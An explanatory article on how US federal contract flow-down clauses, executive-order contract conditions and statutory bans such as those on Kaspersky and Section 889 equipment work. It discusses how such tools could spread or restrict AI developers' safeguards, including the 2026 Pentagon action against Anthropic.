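# Federal contract flow-down clauses and AI safeguards

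## How contract rules pass from the government to subcontractors

A flow-down clause is a contract clause that a company must repeat in its agreements with its own suppliers, so that it binds them too. The United States government attaches conditions to its purchases from private companies. These conditions can cover more than the product or service itself. For example, a company that sells office furniture to an agency may have to keep certain Chinese telecom equipment out of its own network. Flow-down clauses extend some of these conditions to companies that never deal with the government.

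Flow-down clauses could also spread AI safeguards, which are limits that a developer trains into a model, adds around it or writes into its terms of use. Examples include refusals, monitoring and banned uses. In 2026 the Pentagon instead used its contracting powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to drop such limits. Both uses depend on ordinary procurement law.

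### The regulation and the chain of contracts

The main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the Department of Defense, the General Services Administration (the government's central buying agency) and NASA issue jointly (Federal Register, 2023). Much of it instructs contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for an agency, and Part 52 holds the text of the clauses they insert. Agencies add their own supplements, of which the Pentagon's is the oldest. For the most part, a FAR rule binds a company only through its contract. The rule requires an official to insert a clause, and the company takes on the duty by signing.

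The FAR is being rewritten. In 2025 the council that manages the regulation began posting replacement texts part by part, and virtually all agencies adopted them as interim rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Formal rulemaking started in June 2026, and by late September the council had begun eight of 12 planned rulemakings but had given no date for final rules. As a result, many clauses now exist in two versions, the codified one and the interim one that agencies use.

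An agency signs its contract with a prime contractor. The prime contractor buys parts of the work from subcontractors, which in turn buy from others. The interim text in the Department of Energy's *Part 44* (2026) defines a subcontractor as any supplier, distributor, vendor or firm that provides supplies or services to a prime contractor or another subcontractor. The subcontractors have no contract with the agency for that work, so the agency has one party to hold responsible for the result. The rules protect this arrangement by barring a contracting officer from consenting to a subcontract that would oblige the officer to deal directly with the subcontractor, or that would make a court judgment between the two companies binding on the government.

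The agency therefore knows little about lower-tier subcontractors. Some contracts require the prime contractor to get the agency's consent before placing certain subcontracts, but that requirement does not apply to prime contracts for commercial products or services. An agency that buys a commercial software service may not know which companies supply its contractor.

### What makes a clause flow down

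Most clauses bind only the company that signs them. A clause flows down when it contains a paragraph requiring the prime contractor, rather than the agency, to insert it in subcontracts. Because the copied clause includes that paragraph, the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. For example, FAR clause 52.244-6, on commercial subcontracts, requires the contractor to include its terms, "including this paragraph (c)", in the subcontracts it awards. Flow-down requirements often apply only to certain subcontracts. The codified clause, *Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), requires the FAR's business ethics clause only in subcontracts above a set value that run for more than 120 days.

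Commercial products and services, broadly those that companies also sell to private customers, are subject to much lighter rules. Access to an AI model, sold by subscription to anyone, would normally count. Congress has favored commercial purchases since 1994, partly to spare agencies the delay and cost of custom development. By statute, an agency may add clauses to the seller's usual terms only if laws or executive orders require them or they fit standard commercial practice. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic, relies heavily on this history.

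For subcontracts, the exemption works through clause 52.244-6, which lists the clauses that contractors must pass down to commercial suppliers. The interim rules forbid contracting officers from requiring contractors to impose any others. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), an industry group, counted four clauses on the list in 1995 and 27 in January 2025. The Energy Department's interim version has 21, though part of the drop comes from merging several security bans into a single clause.

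The codified list includes the ban on software from the Russian company Kaspersky, the ban on TikTok, and government orders excluding particular suppliers. Similarly, under *Subcontracts for Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2023) in DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement, a contractor must pass a defense-specific clause to a commercial subcontractor only if the clause itself requires it.

If an agency wrote an AI safety requirement and did nothing else, the requirement would bind the prime contractor and probably go no further, because the AI developer at the end of the chain sells a commercial service. It would pass down automatically only if the rule-writers added it to the list, or if an agency with its own statute supplemented the list to reflect that statute. Otherwise the prime contractor would have to negotiate it into the subcontract. The codified clause allows this by letting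 a contractor pass down "a minimal number of additional clauses" that it needs to meet its own obligations.

### Certification and the False Claims Act

A certification is a contractor's formal statement that it meets a condition, and the contractor is legally liable if the statement is false. Regulations often call this a representation, and companies make many of them when they bid. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted interim text in which one provision replaces five older ones covering telecom equipment, supply chain orders, and business with Sudan and Iran.

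How thoroughly a company must check for banned products before it signs a contract currently depends on the ban. Under Section 889, the provision on Chinese telecom equipment in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" before it certifies that it does not use the equipment, but not before it states that it will not supply any. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would apply the inquiry duty to every security ban and give contractors 72 hours to report a violation. The company must review the information it already has, but it does not need to commission an audit, even an internal one. A prime contractor could meet this standard and still know little about what its supplier's supplier uses.

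The penalty for a false statement comes mainly from the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company that never checked its compliance is in a worse position than one that checked and missed something. An invoice can count as false because the company misstated its compliance with a contract condition, even if the work was fine. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court limited this to misstatements that are material to the government's decision to pay.

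Under the False Claims Act, a private whistleblower, often an employee, may sue in the government's name and keep between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers. The Act also covers anyone who causes a false claim, so a subcontractor can be liable even if it has no contract with the government. For example, a supplier can be liable if it lies to a prime contractor about a banned component, knowing that the contractor will rely on the lie when it bills an agency. This is true even if the relevant clause was never copied into the supplier's subcontract.

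These stakes encourage over-compliance, in which contractors give up more than a rule requires because they are unsure what it covers or fear losing business. Dropping one supplier costs a known amount, while a lawsuit over a doubtful certification could cost a contractor three times the government's loss, and its own employees have a financial reason to start one.

### Four tools that look alike

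Public discussion tends to run together several rules that all come out as "the government banned it". They restrain different things.

| Tool | What breaks the rule | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Product requirement | The product delivered lacks a feature or fails a standard | What the agency receives |
| Supply ban | The contractor delivers a named product, alone or as a component | What the agency receives, and often what the contractor uses to do the work |
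| Own-use ban | The contractor uses a named product in its own business | The contractor's systems, even those with no link to the contract |
| Company exclusion | An agency or contractor buys from a named company for work that the exclusion covers | Potentially everything the company sells |

The wording of the regulations can cause confusion about the scope of these bans. The interim text in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) bars agencies from contracting with companies that "operate, provide, and/or use" a list of forbidden products, and leaves the scope of each ban to a separate clause. The proposed rule that Cassidy and colleagues describe separates the bans more clearly. One paragraph covers products that a contractor may not provide or use in performing the contract, and another covers products that it may not use at all, "regardless of connection to contract".

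Those two paragraphs have very different effects. If the government banned an AI model only in contract performance, a consulting firm would have to keep the model out of its government projects but could still use it for other clients. An own-use ban would force the firm to choose between the model and its federal business. Own-use bans can have exceptions, though. The proposed rule would exempt, among other things, employees' use of their personal equipment.

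The two kinds of ban also flow down differently. For Section 889, the codified list of clauses for commercial subcontracts cites only the law's ban on supply, so the ban on use stays with the prime contractor. A condition on a company's whole business can therefore bind only the prime contractor, even when a narrower condition on components applies to subcontractors at every tier.

### Suspension and debarment

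Debarment was the ordinary way to shut a company out of federal business before the supply chain laws, and it still is for fraud, bribery and serious failures to perform. Mondaq's *A Long Overdue Update* explains that debarment bars a company from new contracts across the government for a fixed period, usually three years, after the company has had a chance to be heard. Suspension is the temporary form, used during an investigation or court case, and it can take effect before the company has responded.

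The FAR lets agencies suspend or debar a company only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment" (CustomsMobile's reproduction of the rule, *9.402 Policy*, 2026). Generally, an official sends the company a notice that gives the reasons, and the company may answer in writing or in person. If its answer raises a real dispute about the facts, and no conviction or civil judgment has already settled them, the company may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The official then decides in writing, and needs a preponderance of the evidence to debar.

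This protection is incomplete because, under the FAR, a notice of *proposed* debarment excludes a company immediately. The government defended this rule in the Federal Register (2024) as a way to limit business risk while a case is open. A company can therefore lose contracts for weeks or months before anyone decides whether it did something wrong, although it knows the accusation and can respond to an official.

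Exclusion for supply chain risk falls under separate statutes, which have their own notice rules and allow notice after the fact in urgent cases. TechNet and other trade groups argued in their brief that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic amounted to debarment without the procedure debarment requires. They cited *Old Dominion Dairy*, a 1980 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington found that the government had violated a contractor's rights by damaging its reputation, and so its business, without notice or a chance to respond. The brief is advocacy, but the comparison is fair because either action has nearly the same effect on a company that loses all its government customers.

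### One chain, from agency to developer

An agency that wants to sort a large backlog of documents might buy an analysis service from an integrator, a company that assembles systems out of other companies' parts. The integrator might rent a language model through a cloud reseller, which gets the model from an AI developer, so the arrangement involves four parties and three contracts.

The agency and the integrator sign the prime contract, which contains the FAR clauses, and the integrator also signs the certifications. The integrator then signs a cloud services agreement with the reseller. This agreement mostly uses the reseller's standard terms, but the integrator must add the listed flow-down clauses. The reseller and the developer have a distribution agreement, probably older than the project and written for thousands of customers. The developer signs nothing with the agency, but its usage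 policy still applies further up the chain because the reseller requires customers to accept it. The integrator must either comply with the policy or persuade the agency to do so.

If the agency requires a log of every query to the model, the integrator must provide it, even though this is a product requirement that no commercial flow-down list includes. The integrator can build the logging itself or pay the reseller for it. If the agency wanted something only the developer could provide, such as a change in how the model was trained, the integrator would need the developer's agreement and might have nothing to bargain with.

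Suppose that a listed supply ban applies, and that the integrator inserts the clause but the reseller leaves it out of its agreement with the developer. If the developer then ships a model service containing a banned component, it has not breached its agreement, because the agreement did not include the ban. The integrator is liable to the agency for delivering a forbidden product. The reseller is liable to the integrator, both for the component and for failing to pass the clause on. The chain of contractual liability ends with the reseller. Courts sometimes read a missing mandatory clause into a prime contract, under a doctrine that goes back to *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), but they have generally declined to do this for subcontracts. The agency cannot sue the developer for breach of contract, and the False Claims Act is of little help unless the developer lied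 to someone.

The first question is whether the developer counts as a subcontractor here. The interim rules define a subcontract as an agreement to furnish supplies or services "for performance of a prime contract or a subcontract". A cloud service bought for this project fits that definition. A general subscription that the integrator took out years ago and uses for all its clients fits less clearly, and lawyers could argue it either way.

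The government can exclude the developer as a company however many contracts separate it from the agency, because the interim rules define a "source" as a supplier or potential supplier "at any tier". If an exclusion order covers the agency's purchase, the integrator must take the model out of the work, whether or not the reseller copied any clause. The integrator must also look beyond the product it delivers. The trade groups described the test for Pentagon contractors in 2026 as whether Claude was "touching, in any way" anything they did to perform the contract, which would include code that an engineer had written with its help. They also could not tell whether a cloud platform that did business with the military could keep hosting the model for customers with no government connection.

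## Presidential conditions on contractors, from 1965 to the present

Presidents attached contested policies to federal contracts long before AI. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt ordered agencies to include a ban on racial discrimination in defense contracts, and several of his successors issued similar orders. Executive Order 11246, which Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1965, lasted the longest and is the one economists have studied most. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and any later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Johnson's order in January 2025.

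### The equal employment clause

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 already prohibited most private employers from discriminating, but President Johnson's *Executive Order 11246* (1965) required more of government contractors. Under the National Archives' text, agencies had to put a seven-paragraph clause into their contracts. The contractor promised not to discriminate, to "take affirmative action" so that applicants and employees received equal treatment, and to open its books to investigators. The seventh paragraph, the flow-down, required the contractor to repeat all seven in "every subcontract or purchase order". The Secretary of Labor could exempt some purchases, including standard commercial supplies, small contracts and subcontracts below a chosen tier.

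The condition applied to all of a contractor's plants and offices, including those that did no government work, unless the Secretary exempted a separate facility. It also applied to subcontractors, unlike Section 889's ban on using Chinese telecom equipment.

Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, describes how the rules worked in practice. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write an annual plan for each establishment (plant, shop or office). The plan compared the firm's share of minorities and women in each job group with their share of the qualified local workforce, and set goals and timetables where the firm fell short. Firms in the 1970s rarely met their goals, so the goals did not work as quotas, but firms with higher goals tended to hire more minority workers.

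Enforcement was mild. The Labor Department office in charge reviewed about 1 percent of covered establishments in 2004, and its settlements that year won $34.5 million for more than 9,000 workers. Johnson's order told the Secretary to try persuasion before canceling a contract, and it required giving a company a chance to be heard before debarring it. By 2001 the government had debarred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972. About 60 percent of the 43 returned to federal contracting, after a median of nine and a half months.

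### Whether the condition changed firms' conduct

Firms that seek government work may differ from other firms to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups cannot settle this question. Miller instead used the workforce reports that larger private employers file with the government, covering 1978 to 2004, to follow establishments through the year their firm first became a contractor. He compared them with establishments that never became contractors. His main sample had 36,030 establishments observed both before their first contract and after their last one.

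Before the first contract, the black share of employees at these establishments moved in line with the comparison group. It began to rise as soon as the firm became a contractor, and after five years it was about 0.8 percentage points higher, a gain of about 6 percent on an average share of about 14 percent. The similar trends beforehand are good evidence that the contract caused the rise.

Miller then looked at firms after they stopped being contractors and the rules no longer applied to them. The black share kept growing, by another 0.8 points over the next five years. Miller found little evidence that firms kept up the effort because they hoped to win another contract. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never held one, and the gains persisted no more strongly at those that won one than at those that did not. His preferred explanation is that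 the rules led firms to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff and job tests, which remained useful afterward. He calls his evidence for this suggestive, and he could not rule out other causes, such as employers changing their beliefs about black workers.

Miller found almost no change in the employment of women, and larger gains at firms with several establishments, which auditors had historically been more likely to review. An earlier study by the economist Fidan Ana Kurtulus found a much smaller effect, under 0.1 points, which faded within about four years. Miller argues that Kurtulus's method hid most of the change because it treated former contractors as if the rules had never applied to them.

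In more recent data, however, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) found no effect on hiring or on employment shares for any minority group. Their paper, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, repeated Miller's kind of test on contract records linked to Census data on employers and their workers for 2000 to 2014. They also compared firms on either side of the $50,000 threshold, where the duty to write a plan begins, and again found no effect. Random audits made no difference either. The 2025 revision of the paper reports that audited firms could comply with the law as written without changing their workforce much.

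The two studies overlap for only a few years, so both can be right. Most likely, the condition worked for a time and then became a formality, perhaps because enforcement was weak, although neither study proves that cause. An AI safety clause could also become a formality if it required a developer to write a plan and nobody checked whether the developer followed it.

### How far the Procurement Act lets a president go

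A president needs legal authority to put a condition into contracts, and the usual source is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act. Congress passed the act to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying. The act lets the president issue policies he considers necessary to carry it out, and courts have disagreed for more than 40 years about how much authority this gives him.

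The generous reading of the Act comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). To fight inflation, Jimmy Carter had ordered companies with contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed his wage and price guidelines, which were voluntary for everyone else. Unions sued, and the full court upheld the order. It held that the Act gives the president "broad-ranging authority" to pursue economy and efficiency, and that contractors who held down wages and prices would probably save the government money, even though an agency might sometimes have to turn away a low bidder. The court also required a close link between the condition and the savings, and warned that the president's authority was not unlimited. A dissenting judge thought that Congress had granted much narrower powers.

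In 1995, Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies not to contract with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. His administration reasoned that such employers have longer strikes and less reliable output. Justice Department lawyers supported the order in a legal opinion, noting that every court to consider the question had read the president's power broadly. The D.C. Circuit struck the order down in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). Federal labor law lets employers hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the president could not use contracts to take that right away. *Reich* did not overturn *Kahn*, but it established that a condition fails if it conflicts with another statute, even if it would save money.

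Joe Biden's vaccine mandate led to the sharpest cutback in presidents' power to set conditions on contractors. Executive Order 14042, issued in September 2021, required contractors to follow workplace safety guidance that included vaccination against Covid-19. The mandate applied to employees who worked on or in connection with a covered contract, and to people who shared a workplace with them. The government argued that reducing illness among workers would make contracts cheaper and more reliable. Several states sued, and in December 2021 a federal judge in Georgia blocked the mandate nationwide.

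The Eleventh Circuit (2022) agreed that the mandate was probably unlawful. It read the phrase about an economical and efficient system as a statement of the Act's purpose that gives the president no power by itself. In its view, the president may direct how officials carry out the Act's specific provisions, such as the one on competitive bidding, but none of these concerns vaccination. The court also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance (Haws, Harutyunyan and Bhabha, 2022).

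The Eleventh Circuit kept the injunction against Biden's contractor vaccine mandate for the states and trade association that had sued, but ended the nationwide block. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate* estimated that this would leave contractors in roughly half the states without protection. Appeals courts in New Orleans and Cincinnati also ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit, in San Francisco, sided with the government in 2023, but Biden withdrew the mandate soon afterward, and the court then vacated its decision because the case was moot. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement, so a president's power to set contract conditions still depends partly on where the challengers sue.

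### Order 14173 and the diversity certification

On January 21, 2025, Trump signed Order 14173, which revoked Johnson's Order 11246 after nearly 60 years. The Labor Department took until August 2026 to remove the old regulations, in three final rules (Golden, 2026, *Labor Department issues rules axing affirmative action requirements for contractors*). Contractors' duties toward workers with disabilities and veterans survived because Congress had put them into statutes. *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (National Partnership for Women & Families, Equal Rights Advocates and The 75 Million Project, 2026) urges Congress to restore the old rules through legislation, since a new order would be as easy to revoke as the last one. The brief also credits Johnson's order with "proven success", but the studies it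 cites for this end in 2003.

The new order replaced the old condition with two requirements, which Law and the Workplace's *Fourth Circuit Allows DEI-Related Executive Orders to Proceed* (2026) describes. Each contractor or grant recipient must certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law, and must agree that its compliance with that law is material to the government's payment decisions. A company that signs has therefore conceded much of the *Escobar* test for False Claims Act cases in advance, although its agreement is only evidence of materiality and does not decide the question.

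The order did not redefine illegal discrimination. This was difficult for companies because the administration regarded many common diversity programs as unlawful, and few courts had ruled on them. In May 2025 the Justice Department launched a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring False Claims Act cases on this theory. Its first result was a settlement, so no court tested the theory. On April 10, 2026, IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043 to resolve allegations that it had failed to comply with anti-discrimination requirements in its contracts (Mayer Brown, 2026).

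Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the government was penalizing the kind of policies it had once endorsed. IBM's contracts probably included the clause from Order 11246, because federal contracts normally carried it until 2025. If so, the Justice Department used Johnson's ban on discrimination to punish the kind of programs his affirmative action rules had encouraged.

In February 2025, Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland blocked the certification on free speech grounds at the request of plaintiffs including the National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education. The Fourth Circuit suspended his ruling in March and overturned it on February 6, 2026. According to Littler's *Fourth Circuit Allows Enforcement of DEI Executive Orders to Proceed*, the court agreed that the plaintiffs could sue over the certification. They failed because they had challenged it on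 its face, which meant showing that it had essentially no lawful application, and a rule against unlawful programs plainly has some. The decision left open a challenge by a company that the government had actually penalized for a lawful program. It also left the underlying case undecided, the challengers' lawyers told Bloomberg Government in *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*.

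Other courts split. In May 2025, Judge Timothy Kelly in Washington refused to block the orders in a suit by the National Urban League. A judge in Chicago barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against any of its grant recipients or contractors, because the threat would discourage protected speech. That injunction did not reach other agencies, and the government appealed, according to Ogletree Deakins.

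### The 2026 clause

On March 26, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14398, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*, which turned the policy into a full flow-down clause. The order prohibits "racially discriminatory DEI activities", defined as disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity in hiring, promotion, contracting, the use of resources, or access to programs such as training and mentoring. Contractors must give agencies access to their records and again accept that compliance is material to payment.

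The clause also requires contractors to report any subcontractor conduct they know of, or could reasonably have known of, that may violate the clause. They must also tell the agency if a subcontractor sues them and the suit puts the clause's validity in question. Johnson's clause let a contractor in such a dispute ask the government to join the case to protect the government's interests, but it imposed no general duty to report on subcontractors.

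The condition reached new contracts about four weeks after the president signed it. The council that manages the FAR issued model text on April 17. It changed several parts of the regulation, including Part 12 on commercial purchases, and the clause flows down to subcontractors at all tiers, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Agencies had to use the clause in new contracts above $15,000 from April 24 and add it to existing ones by July 24, according to Frantz Ward's *DEI Compliance Just Changed for Federal Contractors* (2026). Because the council used interim guidance, companies were signing the clause before formal rulemaking.

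The administration makes a moral and an economic argument for the order. The moral argument is that treating people differently by race is wrong whichever race benefits. The economic argument closely follows the Procurement Act. The order claims, without giving figures, that DEI programs cause high staff turnover and a smaller pool of workers, and that contractors pass the resulting costs on to the government.

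Critics dispute where the line falls more than they defend racial preferences. In the *NADOHE et al v. Trump complaint* (2026), Democracy Forward argues on behalf of the diversity officers' association and others that the order penalizes lawful expression about race and violates the rights to free speech, free association and due process. In June, 19 states and Washington, D.C., sued separately, arguing that contractors must guess which activities the government may penalize (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*). In September, the administration asked the court to dismiss the states' case.

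Judge Abelson, who had blocked the 2025 certification, declined to block the 2026 clause on October 14. He reasoned that the order covers only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity, which federal law already forbids (Wiessner 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). Democracy Forward lost the motion but welcomed this reading, adding that the ruling limits the clause to a company's work on the contract that contains it.

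The narrow reading resolves much of the free speech complaint, but the clause can still do harm. A company that breaks the underlying law now also risks the loss of its contracts, debarment and triple damages, so a cautious company may drop a lawful mentoring program that it could have defended in court.

### One form, opposite policies

Apart from their aims, the clauses of 1965 and 2026 have a good deal in common. The differences in procedure mostly favor the government.

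| | Order 11246 (1965, as amended) | Order 14398 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct barred | Discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin | Disparate treatment by race or ethnicity |
| Further duty | Affirmative action, with reports | Reporting subcontractors' possible violations |
| Scope within the company | Every facility, unless exempt | Work under the contract |
| Subcontractors | All, unless exempt | All tiers |
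| Link to false claims | None in the clause | Contractor accepts that compliance is material |
| Before debarment | Chance of a hearing | No procedure in the order; the ordinary FAR rules apply |

The economic arguments for the 1965 and 2026 orders are also similar. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a program under Johnson's order that set minority hiring goals for building contractors, reasoning that shutting minority workers out of the labor pool would raise the government's costs and delay its projects. The 2026 order describes diversity programs as "reducing the pool of available labor". Both arguments fit the economy and efficiency test as *Kahn* applied it, because a president can usually describe a policy as a way to save money. A president could defend an order requiring AI safeguards by arguing that unreliable systems are expensive, and a successor could defend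 an order against safeguards by arguing that a model that refuses tasks is expensive. The stricter Eleventh Circuit reading would make either AI order hard to defend unless Congress had authorized it.

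## Bans on named companies: Kaspersky and Section 889

Congress can end a dispute over the president's authority to impose a purchasing condition by putting the condition into a statute. It enacted such conditions against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab in December 2017 and against Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers in August 2018. Kaspersky and Huawei both sued and lost.

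### The Kaspersky directive and statute

Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to inspect its files and programs. Kaspersky's customers gave that access to a company based in Moscow, and by early 2017 American officials feared that the Russian government could exploit it. At a Senate hearing that May, the heads of six intelligence agencies all told Senator Marco Rubio that they would not install Kaspersky software on their own computers.

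The executive branch acted first. The General Services Administration took Kaspersky off its list of approved vendors in July 2017, and on September 13 DHS issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01. Such directives are compulsory for agencies and, under the definition in the Federal Register notice, can be based on a "reasonably suspected" threat to federal systems. Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start carrying out the plans, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017).

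A DHS official, Jeanette Manfra, explained the reasons for the directive to a House subcommittee in November. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law let the intelligence services compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks. An attacker who controlled the antivirus software would have unusual power over every machine that ran it. These concerns did not depend on Kaspersky having done anything wrong. The directive gave the company about two months to respond before a final decision in December.

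Meanwhile, Congress was writing a broader ban. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed barring only the Pentagon from using Kaspersky software. Senator Jeanne Shaheen offered an amendment that covered every agency, and a version of it became Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018, which Trump signed in mid-December. From October 1, 2018, no part of the government could use hardware, software or services that Kaspersky or its affiliates had developed or provided, "in whole or in part". The directive had covered only Kaspersky-branded products and exempted national security systems, but the statute has neither limit.

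### The Kaspersky clause

Section 1634 restricts agencies and does not mention contractors. An agency could still run Kaspersky code supplied by a contractor, so the council that manages the FAR added a contract clause, 52.204-23, through an interim rule in June 2018. The council also changed the rules for micro-purchases, the smallest federal purchases, which usually need no clauses (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab*, 2018).

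The clause bars a contractor from providing a covered article to the government, and from using one to develop data or other deliverables under the contract. A contractor could therefore keep Kaspersky software on its payroll computers. The official text, *Prohibition on Contracting for Hardware, Software, and Services* (2023), defines a covered article as anything a Kaspersky entity developed or provided, anything that includes such a product, and anything with components that use Kaspersky hardware or software. The definition has to be this broad because Kaspersky licensed its antivirus engine to other companies, which sold it inside products under their own names.

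Under the 2018 clause, a contractor that discovered a covered article had one business day to report the supplier, brand and model to the government. It then had 10 business days to describe what it had done about the problem and why the article had not been caught earlier. The same duty applied if a subcontractor at any tier told the contractor about a covered article. The flow-down paragraph requires the contractor to put the clause in all its subcontracts, whatever their value, including those for commercial products.

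### Kaspersky's bill of attainder claim

Kaspersky sued over the directive in December 2017 and over the statute in February 2018. In the second complaint, it said that no court had ever convicted it of a crime or made an adverse finding against it, and that DHS officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that it had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. Kaspersky argued that Section 1634 was therefore a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial.

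The Constitution forbids Congress to pass bills of attainder, which the British Parliament once used to sentence people to death. American courts also apply the ban to laws that impose lesser penalties, such as banishment, confiscation of property and exclusion from a profession. A challenger must show that the law singles it out and punishes it. The government conceded the first point because Section 1634 names Kaspersky. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that the law did not punish the company under any of the three tests courts use to identify punishment. The court assumed, without deciding, that the constitutional ban protects corporations.

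Under the functional test, which usually matters most, a court asks whether the burden on the company reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment. A burden severely out of proportion to the stated purpose suggests that the real purpose is to punish. The court had no doubt that Congress meant to protect federal computers, and it found the burden reasonable because the government had stopped only its own use of Kaspersky products and private customers could still buy them. Congress also did not have to wait until Kaspersky software had caused provable harm.

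Kaspersky suggested that Congress could have passed a milder law, such as one that expired after a set time, covered hardware and software but not services, or let the company keep federal business if it left Russia. It also suggested leaving the matter to debarment, which would have given the company a hearing. The court replied that debarment stops only new contracts, so it would have left Kaspersky software on federal computers and would not have completely stopped other contractors from using the software in their government work. The court added that Kaspersky would have lost its federal sales under debarment too.

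Kaspersky also objected that many technology firms operate in Russia and that Congress had banned only one. The court answered that experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky in particular, and that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first. Section 1634 also ordered a broader review of how agencies remove suspect products, which helped the government's case.

Under the historical test, a court compares the law with past punishments. Kaspersky argued that the law branded it as disloyal and cited Supreme Court decisions that struck down laws keeping Confederate sympathizers and Communists out of certain jobs. The court distinguished those cases because they involved human beings. It reasoned that a company's reputation is a business asset and that Kaspersky still had customers around the world. The court called the law "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", but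 left open the possibility that Congress could stigmatize a corporation so badly that the law amounted to punishment.

Under the motivational test, courts look for an intent to punish in the legislative record. Kaspersky offered only public comments by Shaheen, which the court read as expressing concern about security. Even a hostile remark by one senator would not have been enough without other evidence.

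Kaspersky challenged the directive under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or lack a reasoned basis. The court dismissed the suit on procedural grounds because Section 1634 banned everything the directive banned and more, so winning would not have helped the company. As a result, no court decided whether DHS had good enough evidence for its directive. A company that Congress bans by name loses its best opportunity to contest the facts and must rely on constitutional claims, which are hard to win.

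The prohibition on bills of attainder binds only legislatures. If an official excludes a company without a statute that names it, the company has no bill of attainder claim, but it can challenge the exclusion under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The court emphasized that private customers in the United States were free to buy Kaspersky products, but they have since lost that freedom. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used a separate power over foreign technology to ban Kaspersky's American sales. *BOD 17-01*, the directive's web page at CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, notes that the company may no longer provide any antivirus or cybersecurity products in the country.

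### Section 889: a ban on supply and a ban on use

Section 889 covers telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, whatever its purpose. It also covers video surveillance and telecom equipment from three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, but only for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure and other national security purposes. The ban extends to subsidiaries and affiliates of all five companies and to services that use their equipment.

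The list can grow without a new law. The Secretary of Defense may add equipment from any company he reasonably believes is owned by, controlled by, or "otherwise connected to" the Chinese government. He must first consult the Director of National Intelligence or the director of the FBI.

Part A of the statute, in force since August 13, 2019, bars agencies from buying any equipment, system or service that relies on covered equipment in a significant way. Part B took effect a year later and bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment, systems or services.

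A company that sells uniforms to the Coast Guard might run its warehouse network on a Huawei router. The uniforms contain no telecom equipment, so the sale complies with Part A. Under Part B, however, the Coast Guard may not sign the contract while the company relies on the router, even though the router has nothing to do with the uniforms. The company must replace it, obtain a waiver or give up the sale.

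Part B can also affect a company that owns no Chinese equipment. Under the council's interim rule (Federal Register, 2020), the ban covers the use of any service that relies on covered equipment. The uniform company could break the rule by renting storage from a data center that depends on Huawei switches. To be certain it complies, the company would need to know what its service providers use, and it may have no right to ask.

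The security case for Part B is that a contractor's network may hold government information or connect to government systems, even if the contract is for something else. This argument is strong for an engineering firm that works on weapons and weak for a caterer. Part B applies equally to both, so agencies don't have to assess each company, but this makes the rule much more expensive.

### Definitions, exceptions and waivers

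Both parts apply only if the covered equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or "critical technology" within it. The interim clause in the Department of Energy text defines the first term as any part that the equipment, system or service needs to work properly. Size and cost do not matter, so a cheap network card counts if the system would not work properly without it.

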